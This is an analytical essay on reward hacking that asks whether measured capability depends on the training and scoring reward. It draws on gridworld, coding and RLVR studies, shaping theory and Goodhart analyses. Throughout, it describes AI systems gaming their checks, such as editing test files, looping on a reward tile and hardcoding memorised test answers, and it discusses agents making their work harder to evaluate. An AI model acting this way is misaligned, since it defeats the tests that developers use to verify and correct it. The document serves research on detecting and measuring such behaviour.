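# Whether measured capability depends on the reward signal in reward-hacking studies

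## The question and the terms it needs

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well on the measure its developers use to train or test it but fails at the task the measure stands for. A common example is a coding model that rewrites a test file so that every test passes. Studies of reward hacking usually train or test a model on a flawed reward, then judge it by a better one hidden from the model. Many also report the model's capability to learn, for instance, whether stronger models hack more or whether training on a flawed reward does lasting damage. Their conclusions often assume that measured capability would be the same under either reward.

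The assumption matters when a model trained on a flawed reward scores badly on the intended task. The training may have made the model less able to do the task, or the model may have kept its ability and done something else, such as editing the tests. The low score fits both explanations, but the fixes differ. Blocking the shortcut may be enough if the ability is intact, whereas a model that has lost the ability needs further training to regain it.

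### Rewards, policies and proxies

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from numerical rewards for its actions. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards (later ones usually count for less), and the value of a policy π, written J(π), is its average return. Training shifts the policy toward higher value. When the agent is a language model, the network is the policy and the text it produces is the action. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic check, such as a set of unit tests or a comparison with a known answer. GRPO, a common training method for RLVR, samples several answers to the same prompt and rewards each one relative to the others.

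Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they train models on a substitute. The intended objective, also called the true or gold reward, scores what the designers want done; experimenters withhold it from the model during training and use it to judge the result. The proxy reward is the imperfect score used in training or reported as a test result. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room is worth one point to the owner, but the proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both rewards, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the intended objective. The two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so a robot that improves on the proxy can get worse at what its owner wants. Skalse and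 colleagues call a pair of rewards hackable if they rank any two of the policies under consideration in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

A loophole is a flaw that lets a wrong answer earn the proxy reward. It is open while a model can use it and closed once the designers remove it.

### Keeping the two rewards apart

To detect reward hacking, an experimenter needs both scores for the same behaviour. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from DeepMind, presented an early suite of environments built for this purpose, in which agents move one cell at a time on boards of at most ten by ten cells. Each environment has a reward function R, which is the proxy reward and which the agent observes, and a performance function R\*, which is the intended objective and which the agent never observes. In the boat race, the agent gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow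 tile in the clockwise direction, while R\* counts its net clockwise progress around the track over 100 steps. Stepping back and forth over a single arrow tile earns as much reward as sailing around the track but makes no progress. In the tomato world, the agent earns reward for every plant that looks watered, and putting a bucket over its head makes all of them look watered.

Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. In both of these environments, the agents collected high reward but scored poorly on R\*. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) rebuilt the suite as text for language models. Without any training on the environments, large models such as GPT-5-mini earned observed rewards well above their hidden rewards in some of them. Smaller Qwen2.5 models initially scored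 near the floor and showed no such gap, but developed one when trained with GRPO on the observed reward.

A low R\* describes how these agents behaved. Their training never rewarded completing a lap more than moving back and forth on one tile, so the score does not show how well they would have completed laps if it had. Leike and colleagues likewise did not blame the agents or their tuning for the result.

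In coding studies the intended objective often takes the form of hidden tests. The makers of *EvilGenie* (2025) held back a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. The remaining cases sat in a file that the agent could read and edit, next to the script that runs them. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, went further and gave hidden and visible tests different jobs across 30 programming tasks. For a SQL database, the visible tests exercise SELECT, JOIN and GROUP BY one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them in a single query, as the written specification requires. Their measure of hacking is the difference between the two pass rates:

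Δ = (visible pass rate) − (hidden pass rate).

An ordinary bug or an incomplete program can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, as Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Countdown-Code*, whose own environment pairs an exact check of an arithmetic answer with a test file that the model can edit. A positive Δ is therefore not always a sign of hacking, though Zhao and colleagues read it that way. This affects one of SpecBench's main findings, that models with lower scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, have larger gaps. Nearly every model had a near-perfect visible score, so Δ is roughly one minus the hidden pass rate, and a weak model that honestly fails to build a coherent program receives a large Δ. Some failures were plainly deliberate exploits, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs in a table, but the gap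 alone does not separate these from incompetence.

### Capability, performance and tendency

Capability is what a model can achieve on the intended task, under stated conditions, when it attempts that task. Performance is what the model does achieve in a given test, and it can fall short of capability. The conditions include the sampling temperature, the tools available to the model and its budget of tokens or queries (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*). A model may have a capability with a large budget but not with a small one.

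An experiment by Çağatan and Zhao shows that performance can fall far below capability. Their standard prompts gave language models the grid and the available actions but no goal. In the boat race, Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged −9.06 on the hidden reward under these prompts. When the experimenters told it to complete laps, it averaged 21.96. Its weights had not changed, so the first score was not the limit of its ability. The related model Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48.42 with no stated goal, so the instruction did not remove every difference between models. A high score can also mislead. In an environment that tests whether an agent accepts being switched off, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a hidden reward of 41.27 because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

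Evaluators call a model's tendency to behave in a certain way a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) contrasts what a system can do with what it tends to do, and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, turn the contrast into a statistical model. For a capability θ and a task of difficulty b, the standard formula for the chance of success is

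Pr(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

and a sets how sharply success rises around the point θ = b. More capability always helps. For a propensity, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, one rising and one falling, so that success is likely only inside a band: an agent can be too reckless or too cautious for the same bet. They also wrote deliberately easy questions, so that a wrong answer would reflect the tendency and not a lack of skill. Reward-hacking studies that want to measure capability need the opposite arrangement, a test in which the tendency to hack has nothing to act on. Closing the loophole is the usual way to get one.

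The hacking rate also needs a careful definition. When Khalifa and colleagues test their models on ordinary coding benchmarks, they count hacks only among the solutions that pass the visible tests. If they counted over all attempts, a model too weak to pass any visible test would have a hacking rate of zero and look honest.

### Sound and complete tests

Whether a proxy score is evidence of capability depends on which outputs the test accepts. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) makes this precise by defining soundness and completeness. Let Ŝ be the set of outputs that pass the test and S\* the set that meet the intended goal. A test is sound if every output that passes meets the goal (Ŝ ⊆ S\*), and complete if every output that meets the goal passes (S\* ⊆ Ŝ). In these terms, a loophole is an output in Ŝ but not in S\*.

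Sunehag's example is a finite set of unit tests for a function that must be correct on every input. Any correct program passes, so the test is complete. A program that stores the tested inputs with their answers and returns a wrong default elsewhere also passes, so the test is not sound. For any test, under the same conditions,

Pr(pass) − Pr(goal met) = Pr(false pass) − Pr(false fail),

where a false pass is an output that passes without meeting the goal and a false fail is one that meets the goal without passing. A complete test has no false fails, so its pass rate can never lie below the true success rate. A sound test has no false passes, so its pass rate can never lie above it. If a test is neither sound nor complete, the two errors can cancel, and a proxy score that equals the intended score is then no proof that the test accepts the right answers.

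Sunehag also compares the least work needed to pass a test with the least work needed to pass it while meeting the goal. If passing alone takes less work, every run that passes with the least work fails the goal. A fully capable system that does as little work as possible would therefore hack such a test, which is one reason why failing the goal is weak evidence that a system is unable to meet it.

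### Two invariances

M(A; B) denotes the measured result of a model trained on reward A and scored by reward B, where A and B can each be either I, the intended objective, or P, the proxy reward. The assumption that measured capability does not depend on the reward splits into two claims, neither of which appears to have a settled name.

Training invariance concerns two copies of one model, trained on different rewards. It holds if they measure as equally capable when the scoring reward stays fixed:

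M(I; B) = M(P; B).

Scoring invariance concerns a single trained model. It holds if the capability estimate stays the same when only the scoring reward changes:

M(A; I) = M(A; P).

Because two rewards may come in different units, a weaker version asks only that several models keep the same rank. Even the weaker version can fail. In the tomato world of Çağatan and Zhao, the order of four language models by observed reward is the exact reverse of their order by hidden reward: GPT-5-mini came first with 13.26 and last with 3.41. (Three of the four hidden scores lie within 0.4 of one another, so the lower end of that ranking is fragile.)

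Measured capability can stay the same across training rewards yet change with the reward used for scoring, and the reverse is also possible. Two copies of a model trained on different rewards can tie on the intended objective while both score far higher on the proxy. When the test is sound and complete, scoring by the proxy or by the intended objective gives the same result, but that result can still show that one copy has become worse.

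*Right in the Right Way* (2026) compares M(I; I) with M(P; I). It trains one model by RLVR on a hackable proxy and, as a baseline, another directly on the gold reward. The proxy-trained model gave up the arithmetic task and modified the test file. Both models were scored with the same reward, as training invariance requires. But the test file was open to editing, so low accuracy describes performance rather than capability. For a claim about capability, M also has to specify whether the loophole is open or closed during the test.

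Some studies define capability by the number of a model's parameters or by the computing power spent on training it. Neither measure contains A or B, so both invariances hold by construction. A model with seven billion parameters, for example, is the same size whichever reward trained it. However, size doesn't show whether a particular training run made the model better or worse at the task. SpecBench's use of MMLU is an intermediate case, because the exam involves neither of the two test suites but training could still change the score.

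### An invented example

Suppose an experimenter makes two copies of a model. The control copy goes through a clean run, which is a training run with the loophole closed. The other copy trains on the proxy with the loophole open. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Training | Scored by | Loophole during the test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | Intended objective | Closed | 40% |
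| Proxy reward | Proxy reward | Open | 86% |
| Proxy reward | Intended objective | Open | 12% |
| Proxy reward | Intended objective | Closed | 38% |

The same model scored 86% and 12% on the same test under two different scoring rewards, so scoring invariance fails by 74 points. If the proxy test is complete, exactly 74% of the model's answers are false passes. The comparison measures how much the proxy overstates success, but it does not measure what the model could have done.

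The same model, scored with the same reward, gets 12% with the loophole open and 38% with it closed. Only the loophole changed, so the 26-point difference is ability that the model had but did not use while the loophole was open.

Training invariance for capability concerns whether two differently trained copies of a model score the same on the intended objective with the loophole closed. Here they score 40% and 38%. If each score comes from 500 independently drawn problems, the standard error of the difference is about 3 points, so the 2-point gap is not evidence of lost ability. It does not prove equal ability either, and scores would also vary across repeated training runs. The clean run represents training on the intended objective only to the extent that the repaired test is sound and complete.

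A study that reported only 40% and 12% would find a 28-point deficit and might call it damage to the model's capability, although in this example 26 of those points come from the open loophole. A study that reported only 40% and 86% would make the opposite mistake and rank the hacking model as more than twice as capable, even though the two scores differ in the training reward, the scoring reward and the state of the loophole.

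The 38% measures performance, so it shows that the model's capability is at least that high, but not how much higher it might be. If the score had been 15%, the experimenter could not yet conclude that the ability was gone, because a model with a strong habit of editing the test file may keep trying to edit it after the loophole has closed and run out of attempts before working on the problem.

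## What theory says about exchanging one reward for another

Reinforcement learning theory usually describes a task as a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each transition, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest value J(π). If the intended objective and the proxy reward have the same optimal policies, an ideal agent, which always finds an optimal policy, gets the same score whichever it trains on, so training invariance holds. Scoring invariance is stricter, because models that fall short of the optimum must also keep their scores, or at least their order.

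### Changes that leave the best policy the same

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number, so the order of the policies stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a less obvious change with a similar effect. They studied reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards to guide a learner. Their method assigns a number Φ(s), called the potential, to every state s. When action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, the new reward is

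R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The added terms cancel along any path. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second, after discounting, adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and the same happens at every later step. After T steps only the ends remain, so, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) writes it, the new return is

G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

In a task that continues forever, the middle term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. In a task that ends, the designer makes this term zero by setting Φ to zero in the final states. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on the starting state, which the policy does not affect. Shaping therefore changes every policy's value by the same amount and preserves the ranking of policies, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out.

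Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, describes a failure of shaping without a potential. An agent learning to ride a bicycle to a goal earned extra reward for progress and learned to ride in circles, because it gained reward while approaching the goal and lost none while moving away. The boat that steps back and forth over one arrow tile exploits the same kind of flaw. Basing the extra reward on a potential removes this flaw. Suppose the potential Φ is 0 in state A and 10 in state B, with γ = 0.9. Moving from A to B adds 9. Moving back adds −10, which is discounted to −9 because it comes one step later, so the round trip earns nothing.

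Individual steps around a loop can still earn a positive shaping reward. If Φ is −10 everywhere and the discount factor is 0.9, every step adds +1 forever. But the discounted sum of these rewards is 10 for every policy, so no policy gains by looping. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this correction to a common simplification.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which *Robusta* (2021) restates in full. If an added reward does not have the potential-based form, there is some environment and some original reward for which no policy that is optimal with the added reward was optimal without it. Such a reward can still be harmless in a particular environment.

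Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes are harmless in a known environment. A new reward R₂ keeps the optimal policies of R₁ if and only if there is a function Ψ of the state such that

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when the action is optimal under R₁. The average is over the next state S′. Ψ acts as the value of each state under the new reward, and the condition requires the old best actions, and only those, to attain it. The other actions can change places freely. Suppose a coding task has three possible outcomes and the intended objective gives 1 for a correct program, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for an edited test file. A proxy that gives 1, 0 and 0.9 has the same optimal policy, but it reverses the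 order of the other two outcomes. An ideal agent does equally well on either reward. A learner that never finds the correct program writes a partial one under the intended objective and edits the tests under the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that practical algorithms often miss the optimum, and suggest that preserving the entire order of policies may be prudent. They leave the exact conditions for preserving that order to later work.

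Some of these equivalences also depend on the environment. If an action can lead to several states, a designer can raise the reward for one and lower it for another without changing the action's expected reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards related in this way can differ by any amount in a second environment, wherever its transition probabilities differ from those of the first. This affects tests of capability. Making a test file read-only changes what happens when a model tries to edit it, so two rewards that favour the same policies during training may favour different ones after this loophole is closed. Positive rescaling and potential-based shaping avoid this problem because their equivalences hold for any transition probabilities.

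A change of reward that preserves the optimal policy can still affect a learner that has not finished training. Many algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which estimate the return from taking each action in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that shaping leads to the same updates as keeping the original reward and adding the potential to the initial Q-values. Two learners, one with shaping and one without, can therefore converge on the same optimal policy but differ in skill after a fixed number of steps. Since real training runs have fixed budgets, training invariance can fail even between rewards that are equivalent in theory.

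### Rewards that never rank policies in opposite orders

Few proxies differ from the intended objective only by shaping and rescaling. A designer might settle for an unhackable proxy, as Skalse and colleagues define it in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. In symbols, with J_I for value under the intended objective and J_P for value under the proxy, the set of policies then contains no π and π′ such that

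J_I(π) < J_I(π′) and J_P(π) > J_P(π′).

Ties are allowed, so the proxy may give the same value to policies that the intended objective values differently. Two rewards automatically satisfy the definition if one of them is trivial, meaning it gives all the policies the same value, or if they are equivalent, meaning they rank the policies identically.

On most infinite sets of policies there are no other cases. The theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions and policies that choose by looking only at the current state. It requires the policy set to contain an open set, which roughly means some policy together with every policy that differs from it by small enough changes in the action probabilities. Any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on such a set are equivalent on it. The set of all stochastic policies meets the condition. (The paper's abstract gives a shorter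 version, that one of the rewards must be constant, which omits the equivalent case.)

The proof rests on visit counts. The visit count F^π(s, a) is the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards weighted by these counts,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F^π(s, a),

so value is a linear function of the counts. Each reward corresponds to a direction in the space of visit counts, and a policy's value rises as its counts move that way. If two rewards point in different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other. An open set has room for a step in every direction, so it always contains a pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. Only rewards that point the same way avoid this, and those are equivalent.

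The cleaning robot shows how randomness can make a pair of rewards hackable. The owner values all three rooms equally, and the proxy now counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen. If the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, there are eight policies and the pair is unhackable. Suppose the robot can also act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner and 0 on the proxy, while cleaning only the attic, half of the time, is worth an average of 0.5 on both. The owner prefers the first policy, but the second scores higher on the proxy.

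The theorem still applies when bad policies are left out. Skalse and colleagues showed that it holds for the set of policies within any fixed distance of the proxy's optimum, and for the set of nearly deterministic policies, because both contain open sets. How far it applies to language models is less clear. A model that samples its tokens gives every token some probability, so it belongs to the open set of fully random policies, but a network of a given size can represent only some of the policies in that set.

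For finite sets the result is weaker. If at least two of the policies differ in their visit counts, then for any reward there is a second, non-trivial reward that is unhackable with respect to it but not equivalent to it. One can find it by gradually turning the direction of a copy of the first reward until two policies it ranked differently tie, just before their order reverses. At that point, the copy doesn't reverse the original ranking of any pair. A finite set has gaps between its policies, so the direction can turn without immediately reversing a pair. The theorem guarantees only that some such proxy exists, so a designer's actual proxy may not be one.

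This difference matters for scoring invariance because an evaluation usually compares a handful of trained models, which is a finite set of policies. The proxy can rank those models correctly even if it is hackable over all policies, but it may not correctly rank the next model, or the same models after more training.

Unhackability is also a strict standard, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. Two rewards are hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite order, even if training would never reach either policy or the difference in value is tiny. Hackability therefore does not guarantee that hacking will happen.

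### When optimising the proxy begins to hurt

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) asked when training on a hackable proxy lowers the intended score. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The researchers used the same visit counts, whose possible values form a convex shape with flat faces and corners. They measured the distance between two rewards as the angle between their directions inside this shape. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically.

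Suppose training starts inside the shape and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the rewards is less than 90 degrees, this also raises the intended score at first. Eventually the path reaches a face of the shape, where some probability has fallen to zero. The path then has to turn and continue along the face, and the new direction may lower the intended score. Every later turn carries the same risk, which grows with the angle between the rewards and with the amount of optimisation.

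In an invented example, a model solves a problem, hacks the test or fails honestly, each with probability 1/3. The intended objective gives 1 for solving and 0 for the other two outcomes. The proxy gives 1 for solving, 1.2 for hacking and 0 for honest failure. The angle between the two rewards is about 69 degrees. Raising the proxy as fast as possible first shifts probability from honest failure to both solving and hacking, until honest failure reaches zero. The model then solves the problem 45% of the time, up from 33%, and hacks the test the other 55%. After that, the proxy can rise only if hacking replaces solving, so further optimization reduces solving to zero.

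Karwowski and colleagues tested how often optimising a proxy reward first raises and then lowers the intended score. They generated grids, trees and random environments of many sizes, paired each intended reward with ten proxies at increasing distances from it, and computed policies under increasing optimisation pressure. This happened in 19.3% of the experiments. That rate depends on how they generated the rewards, and it may be higher or lower for real proxies.

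They also derived a rule for stopping training early. Given an upper limit θ on the angle between the rewards, the rule stops training when the proxy's gain per unit of movement in visit counts drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction. In the invented case with θ set to 69 degrees, the threshold is 0.85. The proxy gains 0.91 per unit on the first stretch and 0.14 on the second, so the rule stops training at the turn, where the intended score is highest. In the experiments the rule prevented every drop, but it was conservative and lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the true angle is larger than θ, the full drop can still occur.

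None of these drops is a loss of capability. Karwowski and colleagues computed their policies by value iteration, an algorithm that works out the best actions from a complete description of the environment. The same algorithm could have found the best policy for the intended reward at any time, if given that reward. Changing an ideal agent's reward therefore changes its performance but not its capability. This doesn't hold for language models, because training on a reward is also how they acquire the skill.

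### Random checker errors

In RLVR, a language model learns from a limited number of sampled answers, and the checker that marks them makes mistakes. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of these mistakes and concluded that the kind of mistake matters more than the number of mistakes.

Random errors are the simplest kind. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The checker accepts a wrong answer with probability a, the false-positive rate, and rejects a correct answer with probability b, the false-negative rate. An accepted answer earns a reward of 1. The expected reward is then 1 − b for a correct answer and a for a wrong one, and one formula covers both:

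E[reward] = a + (1 − a − b)c.

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the expected reward is 0.2 + 0.7c, so a correct answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The errors scale the reward by 0.7 and add a constant. In a task where each attempt is a single answer, this doesn't change the ranking of policies. If 1 − a − b is zero, the reward contains no information about correctness, and if it is negative, wrong answers earn more on average than correct ones.

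The constant a cancels in training because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which is about a + (1 − a − b)p for a large group from a model with accuracy p. This leaves (1 − a − b)(c − p), which is 0.7 times the signal from a perfect checker. GRPO usually also divides by the group's standard deviation, which changes the factor. For a model that answers a quarter of the questions correctly, the factor is about 0.63.

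The same formula applies when the checker scores finished models. Models with accuracies of 40% and 60% pass 48% and 62% of the time. Scoring invariance therefore holds only for the models' ranking, though anyone who knows a and b can recover the true accuracies. This depends on the checker having the same error rates for both models. If half of the weaker model's wrong answers pass the check, its pass rate is 66%, higher than the stronger model's 62%.

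Experiments support the formula only in part. Rad and colleagues (2026), whose work Gupta and Joshi review, predicted that learning slows in proportion to 1 − a − b, drifts when this factor is zero and collapses when it is negative. Their code-generation experiments matched these predictions, except that false positives did more harm than the formula implies. With the factor fixed at 0.3, training ended at 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and at 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with a clean checker. When Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, close to the 75.85% it reached without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30%, although the formula predicts only slower learning.

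Slower learning can also lower the final score. Developers usually train for a fixed number of steps, and many add a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its original behaviour. With a weaker reward signal, the penalty holds the model closer to that behaviour, and more training does not close the gap. Under a fixed budget and a KL penalty, El Mansouri and colleagues (2026) found that random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, though Gupta and Joshi suspect that part of this loss occurred because the training did not use clipping, a common limit on the size of each update. The formula also cannot explain why some models improved when trained on purely random rewards, and researchers disagree about the reason.

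### Errors that the model can cause

The derivation assumes that a stays constant while the model changes. A loophole breaks this assumption. If the checker accepts every answer that overwrites the test file, the false-positive rate depends on how often the model overwrites the file, which training can increase. Gupta and Joshi call a false positive exploitable when the model can trigger it often enough for training to reinforce the behavior.

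Egashira and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error by building false positives into the checkers of arithmetic tasks. With a clean checker, the model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the word "python" triggered a false positive, accuracy ended at 0.6%, and when opening with "Certainly" triggered one, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not adopt a trigger that worked only half of the time. The damage followed the product of how often the model produced the trigger before training and how much extra reward the trigger earned. Training cannot reinforce a trigger that the model never produces, so the same loophole can ruin one model's accuracy without affecting another's.

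Some false positives stay harmless because the model cannot produce more of them. Zhang (2026) trained a model on MBPP, a set of short programming problems whose original tests accept some wrong programs. These tests inflated the training reward, so scoring invariance failed. Training invariance held, since accuracy on held-out tests did not change, and the false positives did not increase over 800 steps.

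### A group of sixteen answers

GRPO samples a group of answers to each problem and gives each answer an advantage, which is the difference between its reward and the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Suppose a model produces 16 answers to a problem with a loophole, of which 4 are correct, 8 are hacks that exploit the loophole and 4 are honest failures.

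With the loophole closed, only the 4 correct answers earn a reward of 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73. With the loophole open, 12 answers earn the reward. The mean rises to 0.75, the standard deviation stays at 0.433, and each rewarded answer gets 0.58.

| Answer | Number | Advantage, loophole closed | Advantage, loophole open |
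|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 | 1.73 | 0.58 |
| Hack | 8 | −0.58 | 0.58 |
| Honest failure | 4 | −0.58 | −1.73 |

The formula for random errors is right here only for the average wrong answer. Eight of the twelve wrong answers pass, so a is 0.67 and the formula predicts a signal one third as strong. But training now encourages the eight hacks and discourages the four honest failures more strongly than before.

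The model still learns the task at first when a loophole is open. A correct answer gets a third of its former reinforcement, but its advantage is 2.31 higher than an honest failure's whether the loophole is open or closed. Training therefore still favors solving the problem over failing at it, but no longer favors solving it over hacking, because a correct answer and a hack earn the same advantage.

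When correct answers and hacks have equal advantages, training still favours whichever is more common. In a simple model, correct answers, hacks and failures each have one adjustable score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. An average update changes each score by the answer's probability times its advantage. If 25% of answers are correct and 50% are hacks, both with an advantage of 0.58, the score rises by 0.14 for correct answers and 0.29 for hacks. Both become more frequent at first, but the share of hacks grows six times as fast. Once the model hacks 80% of the time, solves 10% and fails 10%, a further update lowers the share of correct answers because hacks gain probability faster, even though every correct answer still earns the full reward.

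When all 16 answers in a group earn the reward, each reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the group, even if only one of the answers is correct. Such groups soon become the norm. If 99% of a model's answers earn the reward, about 85% of its groups consist entirely of rewarded answers. In a clean run at 60% accuracy, nearly every group contains both correct and wrong answers, so the model keeps learning.

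This predicts that skill on the intended task will plateau. The share of correct answers falls while the loophole is open, but in the simple model the odds of solving a problem rather than failing without hacking never get worse. If the experimenter closed the loophole and the trained model stopped hacking, it would solve the problem at least as often as before training. It could still score below a model from a clean run, because that model kept learning after the hacking model's groups had become uniform. A lower score in such a test may therefore reflect skill the model never gained rather than skill that training destroyed.

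The simple model gives each kind of answer its own score, but a real network uses the same weights for all of them. An update that encourages hacking may therefore also impair the network's ability to solve the problem, a possibility the simple model leaves out. Gupta and Joshi found no theory that covers exploitable errors under group-relative training, so experiments are needed to determine whether this happens.

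### When evaluation covers only part of the task

Checkers can also become less reliable as models improve. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) modeled this possibility by adapting economic work on how employees divide their effort between tasks their employer can and cannot measure. In their model, output quality has N dimensions, and the evaluation covers only K of them. The agent divides a fixed effort budget B among all N, with diminishing returns in each.

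Let wᵢ be the importance of dimension i to the designer, rᵢ its weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to the designer's real aims. The agent acts as if a covered dimension had weight λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ and an uncovered one had only (1 − λ)wᵢ. Uncovered dimensions lose the most weight, so the agent puts too little effort into them. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking follows from incomplete evaluation whatever the training method.

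For example, suppose there are two equally important dimensions and the evaluation covers only one. Let quality in each dimension be the square root of the effort spent on it, and set B = 1, λ = 0.5 and every weight to 1. An even split of effort is best and gives a quality of 0.71 in each dimension. The agent instead puts 80% of its effort into the covered dimension, and quality in the other drops to 0.45. Its budget, which represents capability in this model, hasn't changed. Wang and Huang treat capability as given, so the reward affects only how the agent uses it, and the model cannot show whether training on a proxy damages ability.

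Wang and Huang then consider an agent that gains tools. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact, so the number of dimensions, N, grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If the resources for evaluation grow more slowly than that, the covered share K/N falls towards zero. For example, if every pair interacts and developers run ten checks per tool, the checks cover about 95% of the dimensions with 20 tools and about 10% with 200. Developers could keep up if they increased their spending with the square of the number of tools. The result also depends on every dimension needing a separate check, and Wang and Huang accept that formal verification might cover all of them, at least for some tasks.

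The number of tools is only a rough stand-in for capability. For capability itself, Wang and Huang explicitly assume that the number of dimensions an evaluation effectively covers never rises as B grows. They reason that more capable agents produce longer and more complex work, and that an evaluation of fixed size captures less about such work. They call the assumption plausible but did not measure whether it holds, and they keep it separate from the axioms behind their proofs. From this assumption, they conjecture that beyond some level of capability an agent would begin to spend effort making its work harder to evaluate, and that further gains in capability could then leave the designer worse off.

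If the assumption is right, proxy scores overstate the success of strong models more than that of weak ones, so comparing models by proxy score exaggerates the difference between them. One measurement in the survey by Gupta and Joshi fits this. Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the share of wrong answers rejected by a checker without reference answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers became stronger. They tested only one type of checker, outside reinforcement learning. The assumption also holds the evaluation fixed while the agent improves, although developers can use better models to build better checkers. Wang and Huang propose testing their claim about tools directly by giving one model more and more tools and measuring quality on dimensions that the evaluation leaves out, but they leave this to future work.

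## Studies that fix capability before choosing the reward

Wang and Huang gave their agent a fixed effort budget and asked how the agent would allocate it. Many experiments have the same structure. The experimenter first picks a measure of capability that does not involve the reward, such as parameter count, number of training steps or score on a general exam. The experimenter then trains models at several levels of that measure on a proxy reward, or gives them a test scored by one, and compares how much they hack.

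A training study of this kind plots M(P; I), the true reward of a proxy-trained model, against the capability level c. Both invariances hold by construction for c but may fail for the skill the network acquires. Checking this requires a second curve, M(I; I), from models trained on the intended objective at the same capability levels.

### Nine proxies in four environments

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) used an early version of this design in four simulated environments. In the traffic environment, the agent controls the acceleration of a few cars among simulated human drivers. In the COVID environment, it raises, lowers or maintains social distancing, on a five-stage scale, in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the glucose environment, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes. In the Atari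 game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river.

Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards of three types. A misweighted proxy has the right goals but weights them wrongly. An ontological error replaces one measure of a concept with another, such as using average velocity in place of average commute time. A scope error measures only part of the domain, such as a single stretch of road. For each proxy, they trained networks whose parameter counts differed by two to four orders of magnitude, then scored them on the true reward.

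| Environment | Proxy | True reward falls | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses velocity in place of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Monitors velocity only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
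| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Includes a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Glucose | Uses health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

The true reward fell in five of the nine cases. In four of those, it fell sharply at a certain size, where the agent also began to behave differently. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

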